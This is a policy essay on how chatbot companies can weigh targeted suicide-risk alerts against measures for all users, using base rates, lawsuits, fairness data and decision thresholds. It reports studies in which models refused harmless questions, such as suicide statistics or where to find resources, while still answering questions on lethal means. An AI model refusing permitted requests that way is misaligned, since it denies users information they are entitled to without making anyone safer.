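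By this count, more than a third of Lawrence's alerts were justified, much higher than the example service's 12.9%. Even so, the superintendent and a board member said that insufficient training had left staff unprepared and overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. Alerts averaged only about four a day over the ten months, although they may have been more frequent at first.

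False flags can also reach a large share of people over time. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a republished investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*, reported that about 10% of students in the Vancouver, Washington, school district were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. At an arts school, the share was about one in four. At the example service, a system with 99% specificity wrongly flags 1% of non-cases each week. If these errors were random, 41% of ordinary users would receive at least one false flag in a year. The real share would be lower because the system would flag some people, such as novelists, many times.

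How much this matters depends on what a flag triggers. A counselor in Vancouver valued the alerts because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. The consequences were more serious in Polk County, Florida, where Lurye reported that the school district's safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida law allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The figures do not show how many of the hospitalizations involved a student in danger, so some may have saved lives. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

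A chatbot company could not safely use emergency services this freely. If the example service sent them to just 1% of flagged users without human review, it would cause about 11,500 visits a week, about 10,000 of them to people who were not true cases. Even when a flag was correct, a visit might be unwise. Saltz and Leibowicz report that people with experience of suicidal crises often describe forced rescue as fraught.

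The company that raises an alert may also have no control over what happens next. In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people in a school chat. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. The case is not a close parallel to a suicide alert, because it concerned a supposed threat to others and state law required schools to report threats of mass violence. But Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Similarly, a chatbot company could ask a relative to check in gently, and the relative might panic and call the police.

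Requiring two reviewers to agree before alerting a user's named contact, instead of relying on one, would spare many relatives a false alarm. If 5% of flagged users have named a contact, and reviewers are as accurate as assumed earlier, this would cut false alarms from about 7,500 to 1,100 a week, but also justified alerts from about 6,300 to 5,400. It would prevent almost seven false alarms for every justified alert lost. That seems worthwhile unless missing a justified alert does at least seven times as much harm as a false alarm, which is quite possible when someone's life is at stake.

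An automatic referral can be unwelcome even when the flag is correct. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a study in which Santos and colleagues (2025) assessed six models' replies to users in mental health crises. The models often behaved safely in other ways, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Someone who has just described her worst thoughts for the first time may feel rejected if the chatbot gives her a phone number and says nothing more.

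### Users who stop being honest

The hardest harm to count happens before anything is flagged, when people hide their thoughts because they fear what a company will do. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid an involuntary hospital stay. Users in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* had similar fears about telling people they knew.

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an early attempt to detect suicide risk on social media. The app scanned Twitter and emailed its users when someone they followed posted words that suggested distress. The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to this and did not know about the emails. Critics pointed out that a bully could use the alerts to find someone at a vulnerable moment, and some people with mental health problems said they would post less openly. Samaritans suspended the app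 after little more than a week. Trusted Contact avoids the worst of these harms because users choose who will receive an alert.

Suppose that good replies and helpline numbers reduce suicide attempts among the example service's true cases by 5%, and that an alert to a contact raises the reduction to 17%. If 5% of true cases have a contact, the average reduction is 5.6%. Now suppose that some users hear that ChatGPT-style alerts exist, assume they apply to everyone, and stop writing openly, so that they lose all the benefit. If more than about 11% of true cases did this, the alerts would do more harm than good. Telling users clearly that alerts are optional could therefore matter as much as the alerts.

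If every true case had a contact, alerts would do net harm only once about 71% of these people stopped writing openly. That threshold is not enough to justify compulsory alerts, such as those in China's draft rules, because compulsory alerts would give everyone a reason to hide their thoughts. The 17% figure also comes from people who received follow-up calls from a professional, not from people whose families learned about their thoughts against their wishes. The people most likely to stop writing openly may also be those at greatest risk.

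A company's data could make this harm look like success, because the number of flags falls when users stop mentioning suicide, just as it would if fewer users were suicidal. Schools have the same problem, since a student who learns that the words "mental health" can trigger an alert might stop writing them on a school account.

### Harms of measures for everyone

A population-wide measure cannot wrongly single anyone out, but most people who receive it do not need it. Someone who has been shown a weekly notice since January may have dismissed it more than 40 times before becoming suicidal in November.

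People get used to repeated messages and stop reading them, as search users do with banners and doctors with frequent alerts. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each appearance of the notice made a user 5% less likely to read the next one. After six months, she would be about a quarter as likely to read it as at first. A message that works well in a short test may therefore fail later. Showing the notice less often would slow the decline, but it might then not appear when somebody needs it.

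Irritation can also do more direct harm. If 0.1% of the example service's users left because of the notice, 100,000 people would go. They would include about 150 true cases, assuming those users were as likely to leave as others. Some might move to the kind of companion app that Liao and colleagues found much more likely to respond harmfully.

Refusals are a stronger measure, so their mistakes do more harm. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study in which McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide at different levels of risk. Gemini refused to answer a question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which a worried friend might ask for. Yet ChatGPT and Claude sometimes answered questions about how lethal particular means were. The companies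 have since released newer models. But the results show that a model can refuse harmless questions and still answer dangerous ones, so a company can't assume that more refusals mean more safety.

Offers of help can also increase demand on crisis lines. In Onie and colleagues' American campaign, a helpline advertisement led to a call 0.6% of the times it was shown. At that rate, a banner shown to the example service's 1,147,000 flagged users would produce about 7,000 calls a week. If a notice to all 100 million users led 0.1% of them to call, there would be 100,000 calls. At 15 minutes each, these would take 25,000 hours, or the working week of 625 counselors. Some callers who are not in immediate danger would benefit from talking to someone, but if the lines had no spare staff, a person in an emergency might have to wait longer. A company that plans to show helpline numbers to everyone should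 first ask the helplines how many more calls they can answer.

### What happens when a company does not act

A company could avoid the harms of escalation by recording flags and doing little about them. The family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI did this. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI that August.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, and by March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The family says the systems never stopped a conversation. They argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, directed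 him to safety resources or sent the messages to a human reviewer, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

Fortune (2025) reported the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered Raine crisis resources but often did not. According to Claims Journal (2025), however, OpenAI said in a November 2025 filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The company denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts and other serious risk factors for years before using it, and that people he had reached out to had ignored him. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT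 the way it was programmed to act.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

The two sides' figures are compatible, since ChatGPT could have suggested help more than 100 times while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages that no person ever looked at. The court has yet to decide whether the company was legally responsible. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that a judge had appointed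 lead lawyers for the plaintiffs. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

If the alleged counts are right, they are a reason for a company to look at repeated flags together. At the example service, one flag means a 12.9% chance that the user is a true case. Two flags would raise the chance to about 94% if their errors were unrelated. The errors are related when a novelist is flagged repeatedly for writing fiction, but a human reviewer could often recognize fiction within minutes. Reviewing Raine's account for ten minutes a week from December to April would have taken about three hours.

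But the complaint describes one teenager, whose messages his family examined because he died. To judge whether 20 flagged messages in a week should have led to an escalation, OpenAI would also need to know how many other users reached that number and what happened to them. Reviewing a few thousand users would be easy, but a million would give the company the same workload as the example service. The flags could also miss obvious danger. The complaint alleges that the last image Raine uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk.

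Lawsuits may distort how companies weigh these harms. A family can sue over a death and point to the flags that preceded it, but nobody can easily sue because a user became afraid to talk. Fear of liability could therefore lead a company to send too many alerts. It could also lead a company to detect less, since a record of flags may later be used as evidence that it knew about the danger.

Sophie Rottenberg's death shows how hard it is to know whether an alert would have helped. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her human therapist, parents and best friend did not know she was suicidal. Months later, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop. ChatGPT had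 recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

An alert might have given her family the information they lacked. People close to her might well have acted on it, and the professional she was already seeing could have changed her care. Trusted Contact did not exist then, however, and it would have worked only if she had named someone in advance. A compulsory alert would not have needed her agreement, but if she had known about it, she might have hidden her thoughts from ChatGPT as well.

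Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If Reiley is right, preserving Rottenberg's willingness to confide in ChatGPT would have had little value unless it led her toward someone who could help. ChatGPT could have asked why it was so hard to tell her parents or her therapist, and offered to help her write the first message. That would have been less likely than an alert to frighten her into silence, but she could still have said no.

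## Judging whether each strategy is fair

A notice burdens every user, while mistaken alerts burden a few. Even if a company knew which strategy prevented more suicide attempts, it would still have to justify its choice to the users burdened by it.

### Small burdens for everyone

The moral case for population-wide measures is that small burdens shared by everyone can prevent grave harm to a few. The main objection is that almost everyone who bears the burden would have been safe without it, a pattern known as the prevention paradox.

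This objection is weak against a light measure that works. Suppose a five-second weekly notice, shown to 100 million users, reduced suicide attempts by 3%. If 0.6% of those users would otherwise attempt suicide in a year, the notice would prevent 18,000 attempts. The average user would spend about four minutes a year reading it, and her own chance of an attempt would fall by about 1 in 5,600. Many people would accept that trade for themselves, even if they cared about nobody else. But if the notice didn't work, all 100 million users would waste those four minutes. Strong measures are also harder to defend this way. A refusal can deny a nurse an answer she needs for her work while hardly changing her own risk, so it has to be justified mainly by how it protects other people.

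The philosopher Stephen John, in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, recalls an epidemiologist who praised Rose's population strategies in a talk, then complained afterward that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80. The epidemiologist asked why anyone bothered with people like his friend instead of reckless young drivers. John doesn't think such reactions are simply irrational. We have an ethical reason to help the people at greatest risk and another to improve the health of the whole population, and sometimes no policy does both.

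John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, considered whether ex-ante contractualism could resolve this conflict. On this theory, a policy must be justifiable to each person, given the risks that person faces before anyone knows who will be harmed. He concluded that the theory matches our intuitions in many cases of the prevention paradox, but perhaps not in all. A chatbot company applying it would consider how a policy looks to the user with the most to lose, as well as to the average user.

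### Whether the person in danger now comes first

The strongest moral argument for targeting is that people in the greatest need have the strongest claim to help. Philosophers have debated this as a choice between saving identified lives, such as a patient who will die without treatment, and saving statistical lives, those of people who survive because of prevention but whom no one can identify.

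In *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, Kelleher (2013) discusses an example by Norman Daniels. Alice will die unless she receives all five available tablets. Five other people each have a one-in-five chance of dying of the same disease, and one tablet each would remove that risk. Either choice saves one life on average, but Daniels would treat Alice because the risk is concentrated in her. He suspects, however, that concentration is only a tie-breaker and would not justify treating Alice if the tablets could save more lives in the other group.

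Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler reply that someone in the larger group will eventually be as badly off as Alice, and that this future patient is just as real. Kelleher disagrees because he thinks the strength of a person's claim depends on the risk they face beforehand. Suppose Alice has a 99% chance of dying, and we cure someone else's headache instead of helping her. If she survives by luck, we have still wronged her, but Brock and Wikler's view implies that she had no claim to our help.

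Kelleher nevertheless denies that Alice must come first. He imagines two automated firing squads and supposes that we have time to stop only one. The first will kill a lone prisoner, and the second will kill one of 1,000 prisoners at random. He sees no moral reason to prefer stopping either, even though the lone prisoner has by far the strongest individual claim. Kelleher, Daniels, and Brock and Wikler disagree about individual claims, but all favor prevention when it would save more lives than rescue.

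Most flagged chatbot users are not in Alice's position. By the earlier figures, fewer than one in 100 flagged users of the example service is a true case who will attempt suicide within a year, so they are mostly statistical lives too. Someone who writes that she plans to end her life tonight is much closer to Alice, but her urgent case doesn't justify an equally strong response to every flag.

Tony Hope used a different thought experiment to show how an impulse to rescue can lead to more deaths. A miner is trapped, and each rescuer is safer in a larger party. With 100 rescuers, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so probably none will. If 100,000 join, each rescuer's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but about ten will die to save one miner. Hope compares this to a health service that pays more to save a life through treatment than through prevention.

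Kelleher objects that Hope's rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a health service that neglects prevention only leaves people with the risks they already had. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. On this view, a chatbot company has a stronger duty to correct a model that harms hopeless users by agreeing with them than to help users by adding break reminders.

Kelleher also considers whether people at low risk should protect themselves, for example by eating better instead of taking a cholesterol drug. He answers that few people will make an effort for a tiny benefit, and that judging who could have helped themselves invites moralizing. The suggestion is even weaker for a chatbot's harmful replies, because users can take breaks without a reminder but cannot retrain the model.

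Targeted safeguards have their own version of the prevention paradox. The example service wrongly flags almost seven people for every person in crisis it finds. If reviewers read all the flagged conversations, most of the people who lose some privacy gain nothing from it, and that loss is more serious than losing a few seconds. The people in crisis have the strongest claim to help, but they also have the most to lose if the company tells somebody about their thoughts against their wishes.

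### Who gains from an offer to everyone

Giving everyone the same thing can widen inequality. Frohlich and Potvin (2008), in *Transcending the Known in Public Health Practice*, called this the inequality paradox. They argued that population-wide measures may fail some groups because public health workers' social and cultural assumptions do not fit those groups' lives. According to *A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions*, they also argued that these measures leave causes such as poverty untouched and that better-off people may be more able to benefit.

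Suppose the yearly risk of a suicidal crisis is 2% for isolated users and 1% for well-connected ones. A new feature reduces the risk by 10% for isolated users and by 30% for well-connected users, who use it more. The risks fall to 1.8% and 0.7%. Both groups are safer, but isolated users now have about 2.6 times the risk of well-connected users, up from twice.

Withholding the feature would make the figures more equal without helping anybody. More importantly, a measure's effect on inequality depends on what it requires of people. A break reminder that users must find in the settings favors those with the time and confidence to look for it, while better default replies reach everyone who talks to the model. If isolated users have received more of the harmful replies because they confide in the chatbot more, correcting those replies should narrow the gap.

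Frohlich and Potvin wanted to keep measures for everyone and add work with vulnerable populations, groups whose shared social circumstances expose them to many risks at once. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot similarly proposed "proportionate universalism" in his 2010 review of health inequalities in England, in which everyone receives help but its scale and intensity increase with disadvantage.

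An adult can use Trusted Contact only if she has someone to name. According to one theory that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, people can come to desire suicide when they feel both that they are a burden and that they are disconnected from others. Some of the users in greatest danger may therefore have nobody they would choose.

Suppose this is true of 50,000 of the example service's 150,000 true cases. The 7,500 true cases with a contact would then all be among the other 100,000. A successful campaign at sign-up might raise that 7,500 to 60,000, but the feature would still not protect the 50,000. Help scaled to need would also offer something to users who leave the box empty, such as a regular call from a trained volunteer.

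### Unequal errors in predicting suicide

A targeted measure is also unfair if the system that triggers it works much better for some groups than for others. Yates Coley and colleagues tested for this problem using records of nearly 14 million mental health visits by 1.4 million American patients. They built two models to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit, one with a standard statistical method and one with machine learning.

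Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) reports how well the models ranked visits by risk. Each percentage below is the chance that a model scored a visit followed by suicide higher than one that was not. Random scoring would give 50%.

| Patients | Standard model | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| White | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Hispanic | 85.5% | 83.1% |
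| Asian | 83.4% | 88.2% |
| Black | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 59.9% | 64.2% |
| Race or ethnicity not recorded | 64.0% | 67.6% |

The difference is larger when a health system has to act on the scores. According to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), the 5% of visits that one model rated riskiest included nearly half of the suicides among White patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients. A program that helped only the top 5% would have missed almost everyone in these three groups who went on to die by suicide.

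Coley and colleagues suggest several causes. These patients have more trouble getting mental health care and receive fewer diagnoses when they do, so their records contain less evidence of risk. Officials may also misclassify some of their suicides as accidents. Chance could also play a part, because only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients were followed by suicide.

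Other models have done better. Kaiser Permanente's Washington branch found no racial or ethnic disparity in the model it used, which predicted suicide attempts rather than deaths. Healio (2023) reported that a model predicting attempts, tested on 254,777 patients in Northern California, also ranked risk about equally well in every group. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two published models at a health service in the southwestern United States. For attempts within 90 days, one model ranked visits correctly 81% of the time and the other 68%, compared with 66% for the service's existing screening. That screening identified none of the patients who died by suicide. A company therefore has to measure how fair both approaches are, because it cannot assume that a model will fail a particular group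 or that screening everyone will be fairer.

Even if a model were equally accurate for every group, the health system would still have to choose what counts as fair. In the California data, suicide attempts followed 4.6 of every 1,000 visits by patients whose race was unreported or fell outside the main categories, and 19.3 of every 1,000 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Suppose a model had 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups. About 3.6% of its flags would be correct in the lower-risk group and 13.6% in the higher-risk group. To make flags equally reliable, the health system would have to set a different threshold for each group, and the model would then miss a different share of true cases in each. When a false flag does little harm, equal sensitivity seems more important than equally reliable flags, because a patient whose case is missed may die.

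### Language, dialect and identity

Chatbot companies have a similar problem with language. Most of the research and resources behind chatbot safeguards are in English, yet 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries, according to a World Health Organization figure cited by Saltz and Leibowicz.

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 crisis scenarios into 29 languages. People judged the urgency of each scenario consistently across languages, but language models sometimes rated the same scenario anywhere from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". These were general crises, so the result doesn't show how often a model would misjudge suicidal thoughts.

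The closest evidence on suicide is mixed. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested older models on posts about depression or suicidal thoughts in six languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the posts into English and back, its score fell by 0.07 on every set. But *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that translating calls into English could preserve a model's performance, while some models that worked directly in Arabic labeled every caller as at risk.

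Dialect can also cause errors within English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested systems that detect emotions in African American English. One system's false positive rate was 25% in texts with few features of the dialect and 60% in texts with many. The best systems wrongly detected anger and disgust more often and joy less often in these texts. A suicide detector with the same weakness might mistake a user's despair for hostility.

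The same group can suffer from both false flags and missed cases. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems that detect hateful messages in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Roman alphabet, which widened the gap between those two and the rest. Two of the three researchers work for a company in the safety business, and the tests did not cover suicide.

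Their paper also warns against reporting only false positives. A detector that couldn't recognize a crisis in a language, and so never flagged anyone who wrote in it, would have a specificity of 100% for that language. It would seem to treat those users better than anyone else while leaving them unprotected. A company should publish sensitivity and specificity together for each language.

A company also has to decide whose judgment defines an error. In *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), three peer-support workers and three clinicians in Singapore labeled the same 30 indirect expressions of distress, some of them in local or coded language. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, average agreement was 0.51 among the peer-support workers and 0.55 among the clinicians. The researchers then built an automated judge from each person's labels. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies met the standard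 64.8% of the time according to one peer-support worker's judge and 90.5% according to another's. Some of that difference arose because the judges had different numbers of requirements for a good reply. Averaging such opinions could hide a disagreement about what people in a particular community need.

Replies that are equally safe can still treat people unequally. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight" to real posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, then gave the posts to six models. For each model, the rates of recognizing suicide risk and offering crisis resources differed by less than two percentage points between marginalized and majority identities. But several models were more likely to assume that a person's identity was causing their distress when that identity was marginalized.

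Models made these assumptions most often about immigrants. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 14% of its replies to one set of posts and 34% of its replies to another. In one example, a model mentioned a White writer's "financial worries" but told an immigrant with the same worries that "your immigration status" was adding to the stress. Yet fewer than 3% of immigrants received a resource meant for immigrants. Instructions written with a clinician reduced such assumptions to below 1% of replies, but the models then also engaged less with identity in general. Judd and colleagues also found that the model they tested responded differently depending on the risk factor a person mentioned.

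### Adults treated as teenagers

Age prediction can apply protections meant for minors to adults. Suppose 5% of the example service's users are under 18, and its system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The system would move 4.5 million teenagers and 4.75 million adults to the restricted version. More than half of the users moved would be adults, even though teenagers are far more common than users with suicidal plans.

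Adults mistaken for teenagers would lose some features until they proved their age, which would be harder for some than for others. Someone with a passport and a good phone camera could fix the mistake in minutes. Someone who has no ID, or who fears giving one to an outside company, might stay in the teen version. If the system relied on topics and times of use, as ChatGPT's may, adults who had returned to school could be more likely to be mistaken for teenagers. Mistaking a teenager for an adult can be more dangerous, so it is reasonable to misclassify some adults, but the company should offer several ways to correct the mistake.

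### Consent, privacy and the right to refuse

A user may accept software scanning her messages but object to a stranger reading them, or accept a human reviewer but not a message to her sister. Agreeing to a company's terms when she opens an account is weak evidence that she accepts all three. Before she confides anything, she needs to know that software looks for signs of risk, when a person might read her words, and who else might hear about them. Trusted Contact asks for consent to an alert in advance and warns the user again before a review, which is much better than a general clause in the terms.

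Clinicians sometimes override a patient's wishes, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians also accept a duty of care and enforceable legal limits on when and how they act. A chatbot company that reads conversations and alerts relatives takes on some of a clinician's power without the same obligations. It could reduce the imbalance by publishing its criteria for escalation, limiting who can see a flagged conversation, and giving users a way to complain about a mistaken alert.

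Privacy can conflict with equal treatment, because a company cannot compare its errors across racial groups unless it knows which group each user belongs to. Asking everyone would mean storing their race alongside their most private conversations. A voluntary study, like the one in which Ash's users agreed to share their sessions, is safer, but people who distrust the company may not take part. The study would then have the least data on the users most likely to hide their thoughts.

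A user can refuse a helpline banner by closing it, and an offer of a phone call by saying no. The chatbot can respect her refusal while still considering her safety and leaving the offer open. Refusal is harder to judge when she agreed in a calm moment to have a contact alerted, then removes that contact during a crisis. Allowing the removal keeps her in control but may defeat the purpose of planning ahead. A company could let users choose in advance whether a removal takes effect at once or after a day, so that the delay applies only to people who want protection from their own later decision.

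Users cannot choose whether a model refuses to give dangerous information or how it replies by default. A company can justify both safeguards without individual consent because neither reveals anyone's private information, but it should still tell users what the model will not discuss.

### When the police respond

Sending emergency responders can be much more dangerous for some people than for others, and can even threaten their lives. Saltz and Leibowicz report that people with experience of suicidal crises are particularly concerned about emergency intervention for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence.

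Equal error rates would not make it fair to send police to flagged users. If police visits were three times as likely to injure members of one group, that group would suffer three times as many injuries from the same number of false flags. If the detector also misread that group's dialect and wrongly flagged its members twice as often, their risk of injury from a false flag would be six times as high.

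An alert to a relative carries the same danger if the relative calls the police. The user knows better than the company how serious that danger would be, so when she names a contact, the company could ask what she would want that person to do and include her answer in any alert.

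## Choosing the combination and setting thresholds

A fair measure may still prevent too little harm to justify its drawbacks. To choose a combination, a company has to compare how many suicide attempts each measure would prevent, then decide how confident it must be in a flag before each kind of response.

### The break-even comparison

Suppose a population-wide measure prevents a share *u* of all suicide attempts. A targeted measure can prevent an attempt only if the system flags the person, the person receives the help, and the help works. Its share is therefore a product:

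**Share of attempts prevented = sensitivity × uptake × effect**

Sensitivity here means the share of people who would otherwise attempt suicide whom the system flags. Uptake is the share of those flagged people who receive the help, and effect is the reduction in attempts among those who receive it. The population-wide measure prevents more attempts if *u* is larger than the product of sensitivity, uptake and effect.

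A targeted program might use a system with 50% sensitivity and offer the people it flags a safety plan with follow-up calls, which half of them accept. If the calls reduce attempts by 17%, the program prevents 50% × 50% × 17%, or 4.25%, of all attempts. A population-wide measure has to prevent more than that to be the better choice. The 50% sensitivity is slightly generous, since Spittal and colleagues found pooled sensitivities generally below it.

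| Targeted measure | Sensitivity | Uptake | Effect | *u* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and calls | 50% | 50% | 17% | 4.25% |
| The same, with few takers | 50% | 2% | 17% | 0.17% |
| Strong, well-accepted treatment | 50% | 80% | 53% | 21.2% |
| Safety plan and calls after a chatbot's flag | 13% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

Chatterjee reported that Trusted Contact was hard to find, and uptake of 2% is plausible for an optional feature with that problem. At that uptake, improving the detector helps little. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of attempts prevented from 0.17% to 0.34%, whereas persuading half of users to accept the help would raise it to 4.25%.

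The 53% in the third row is the effect Ross and colleagues assumed for cognitive behavioral therapy, and the 80% uptake is invented. Almost no population-wide measure could prevent as large a share of attempts as such a program, but a chatbot company could hardly afford it. At $1,088 per person, treating 80% of the users the example service flags in a single week would cost about $1 billion. The service would have to limit the therapy to a much smaller group, which would lower the sensitivity and therefore the share of attempts prevented.

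The last row is the most realistic for a chatbot because, by the earlier calculation, users who show signs of planning or intent account for only about 13% of attempts.

Under the assumptions used earlier, better default replies would prevent 1.3% or 6.5% of attempts, depending on how much harm bad replies now do. Both figures are higher than the 1.1% in the last row, though the lower one only slightly. A company deciding where to spend more money should therefore try to measure the harm its replies cause.

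Applying the formula to trial results can count uptake twice. Results from SPOT, the trial of online outreach, already include people who ignored the offer, so multiplying them by uptake would understate the effect.

### Using both

Companies rarely have to choose only one strategy. If a population-wide measure reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, whether or not they also receive targeted help, the two effects are independent and combine as follows, where *t* is the share that the targeted measure prevents:

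**Combined share = 1 − (1 − *u*) × (1 − *t*)**

With *u* at 3% and *t* at 4.25%, the combined share is 7.1%, almost the sum of the two. Small effects overlap very little, so a company that already has good default replies would still get nearly the full benefit of a targeted program.

The effects might not be independent, though. Replies that invite people to talk openly give the detector more evidence, which raises *t*, but alerts that frighten people into silence lower *u*. Suppose an alert system with 2% uptake prevents 0.17% of attempts but makes users so guarded that *u* falls from 3% to 1%. The combination would prevent about 1.2% of attempts, less than half as many as the replies would prevent alone.

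### How certain a flag has to be

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the benefit of responding to a correct flag, and *H* the harm of responding to a false one. On average, responding gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *H*. The gain is larger when:

***p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)**

Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine almost 50 years ago. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*). Doctors often follow it by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor would want to be almost certain that a suspicious lung lesion was cancer before starting chemotherapy.

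Applying the rule to a chatbot requires a common unit for *B* and *H*, such as hours of life in full health. In Ross and colleagues' model, follow-up calls to people with a 0.8% risk of attempting suicide were worth about ten hours per person. If 6% of true cases would attempt suicide within a year, as assumed earlier, the same calls would be worth about 75 hours per true case. The calls also cost the equivalent of ten hours per person, which leaves a net benefit of 65 hours. The other figures in the table are invented, except the benefit in the last two rows, which is assumed to equal that of the calls before costs.

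| Response | Harm if the flag is wrong | Benefit if it is right | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supportive question | 1 minute | 5 hours | 0.3% |
| Crisis resources | 5 minutes | 10 hours | 0.8% |
| Safety plan and calls | 10 hours | 65 hours | 13% |
| Human review | 5 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| Alert to a chosen contact | 100 hours | 75 hours | 57% |
| Visit from emergency services | 1,000 hours | 75 hours | 93% |

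Suppose there is a 2% chance that the woman who called herself a burden in an email about sick leave is in crisis. That is high enough for the chatbot to ask how she is doing, and even to mention a helpline, but far too low for a stranger to read her conversation or for anyone to write to her mother.

People who cannot put a number on harm can apply the rule in reverse. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) start from the probability and ask how much worse doing too little must be than doing too much to justify acting. At 20%, it must be at least four times as bad, and for the woman with the email, at least 49 times. Most people could say with some confidence whether failing to act would be that much worse if the action were a kind question, or if it were a message to her family.

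The more urgent the danger, the less certainty a response requires. If a user's chance of attempting suicide without help were 50% instead of 6%, an equally effective response would be worth about 625 hours to her, and the threshold for calling emergency services would fall from 93% to 62%. But the rule works only if the response helps the people who are correctly flagged. If a police visit would do a particular user more harm than good even when she is in danger, *B* is negative and no amount of certainty justifies the visit.

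Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice. In the table, *p* is the chance that a user shows signs of planning or intent, and *B* already allows for the 94% of such users who would not attempt suicide within a year. Multiplying *p* by 6% as well would make the company far too reluctant to act.

When a system predicts suicide attempts directly, the threshold is the harm of the response divided by its relative effect. If a response caused one person in 1,000 to attempt suicide and prevented 17% of the attempts that would otherwise happen, it would do more good than harm only for people whose risk of an attempt was above about 0.6%.

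#### From one flag to a cutoff

The rule applies to each flagged user, not to the average. About 12.9% of the example service's flags are correct, but the strongest flags might be correct 90% of the time and the weakest 1%. The cutoff for each response should be where the weakest flag that triggers it is just likely enough to be correct.

This requires a well-calibrated score, meaning that about 60 in 100 users who score 60% are true cases. Seyedsalehi and Fazel complain that suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration, although poor calibration leads to too much or too little treatment. A company shouldn't assume that a classifier's "90% confidence" means a 90% chance that the user is at risk.

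To compare whole policies, statisticians calculate a net benefit, described in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. In terms of the number of users flagged, it is:

**Net benefit = true flags − false flags × (*H* ÷ *B*)**

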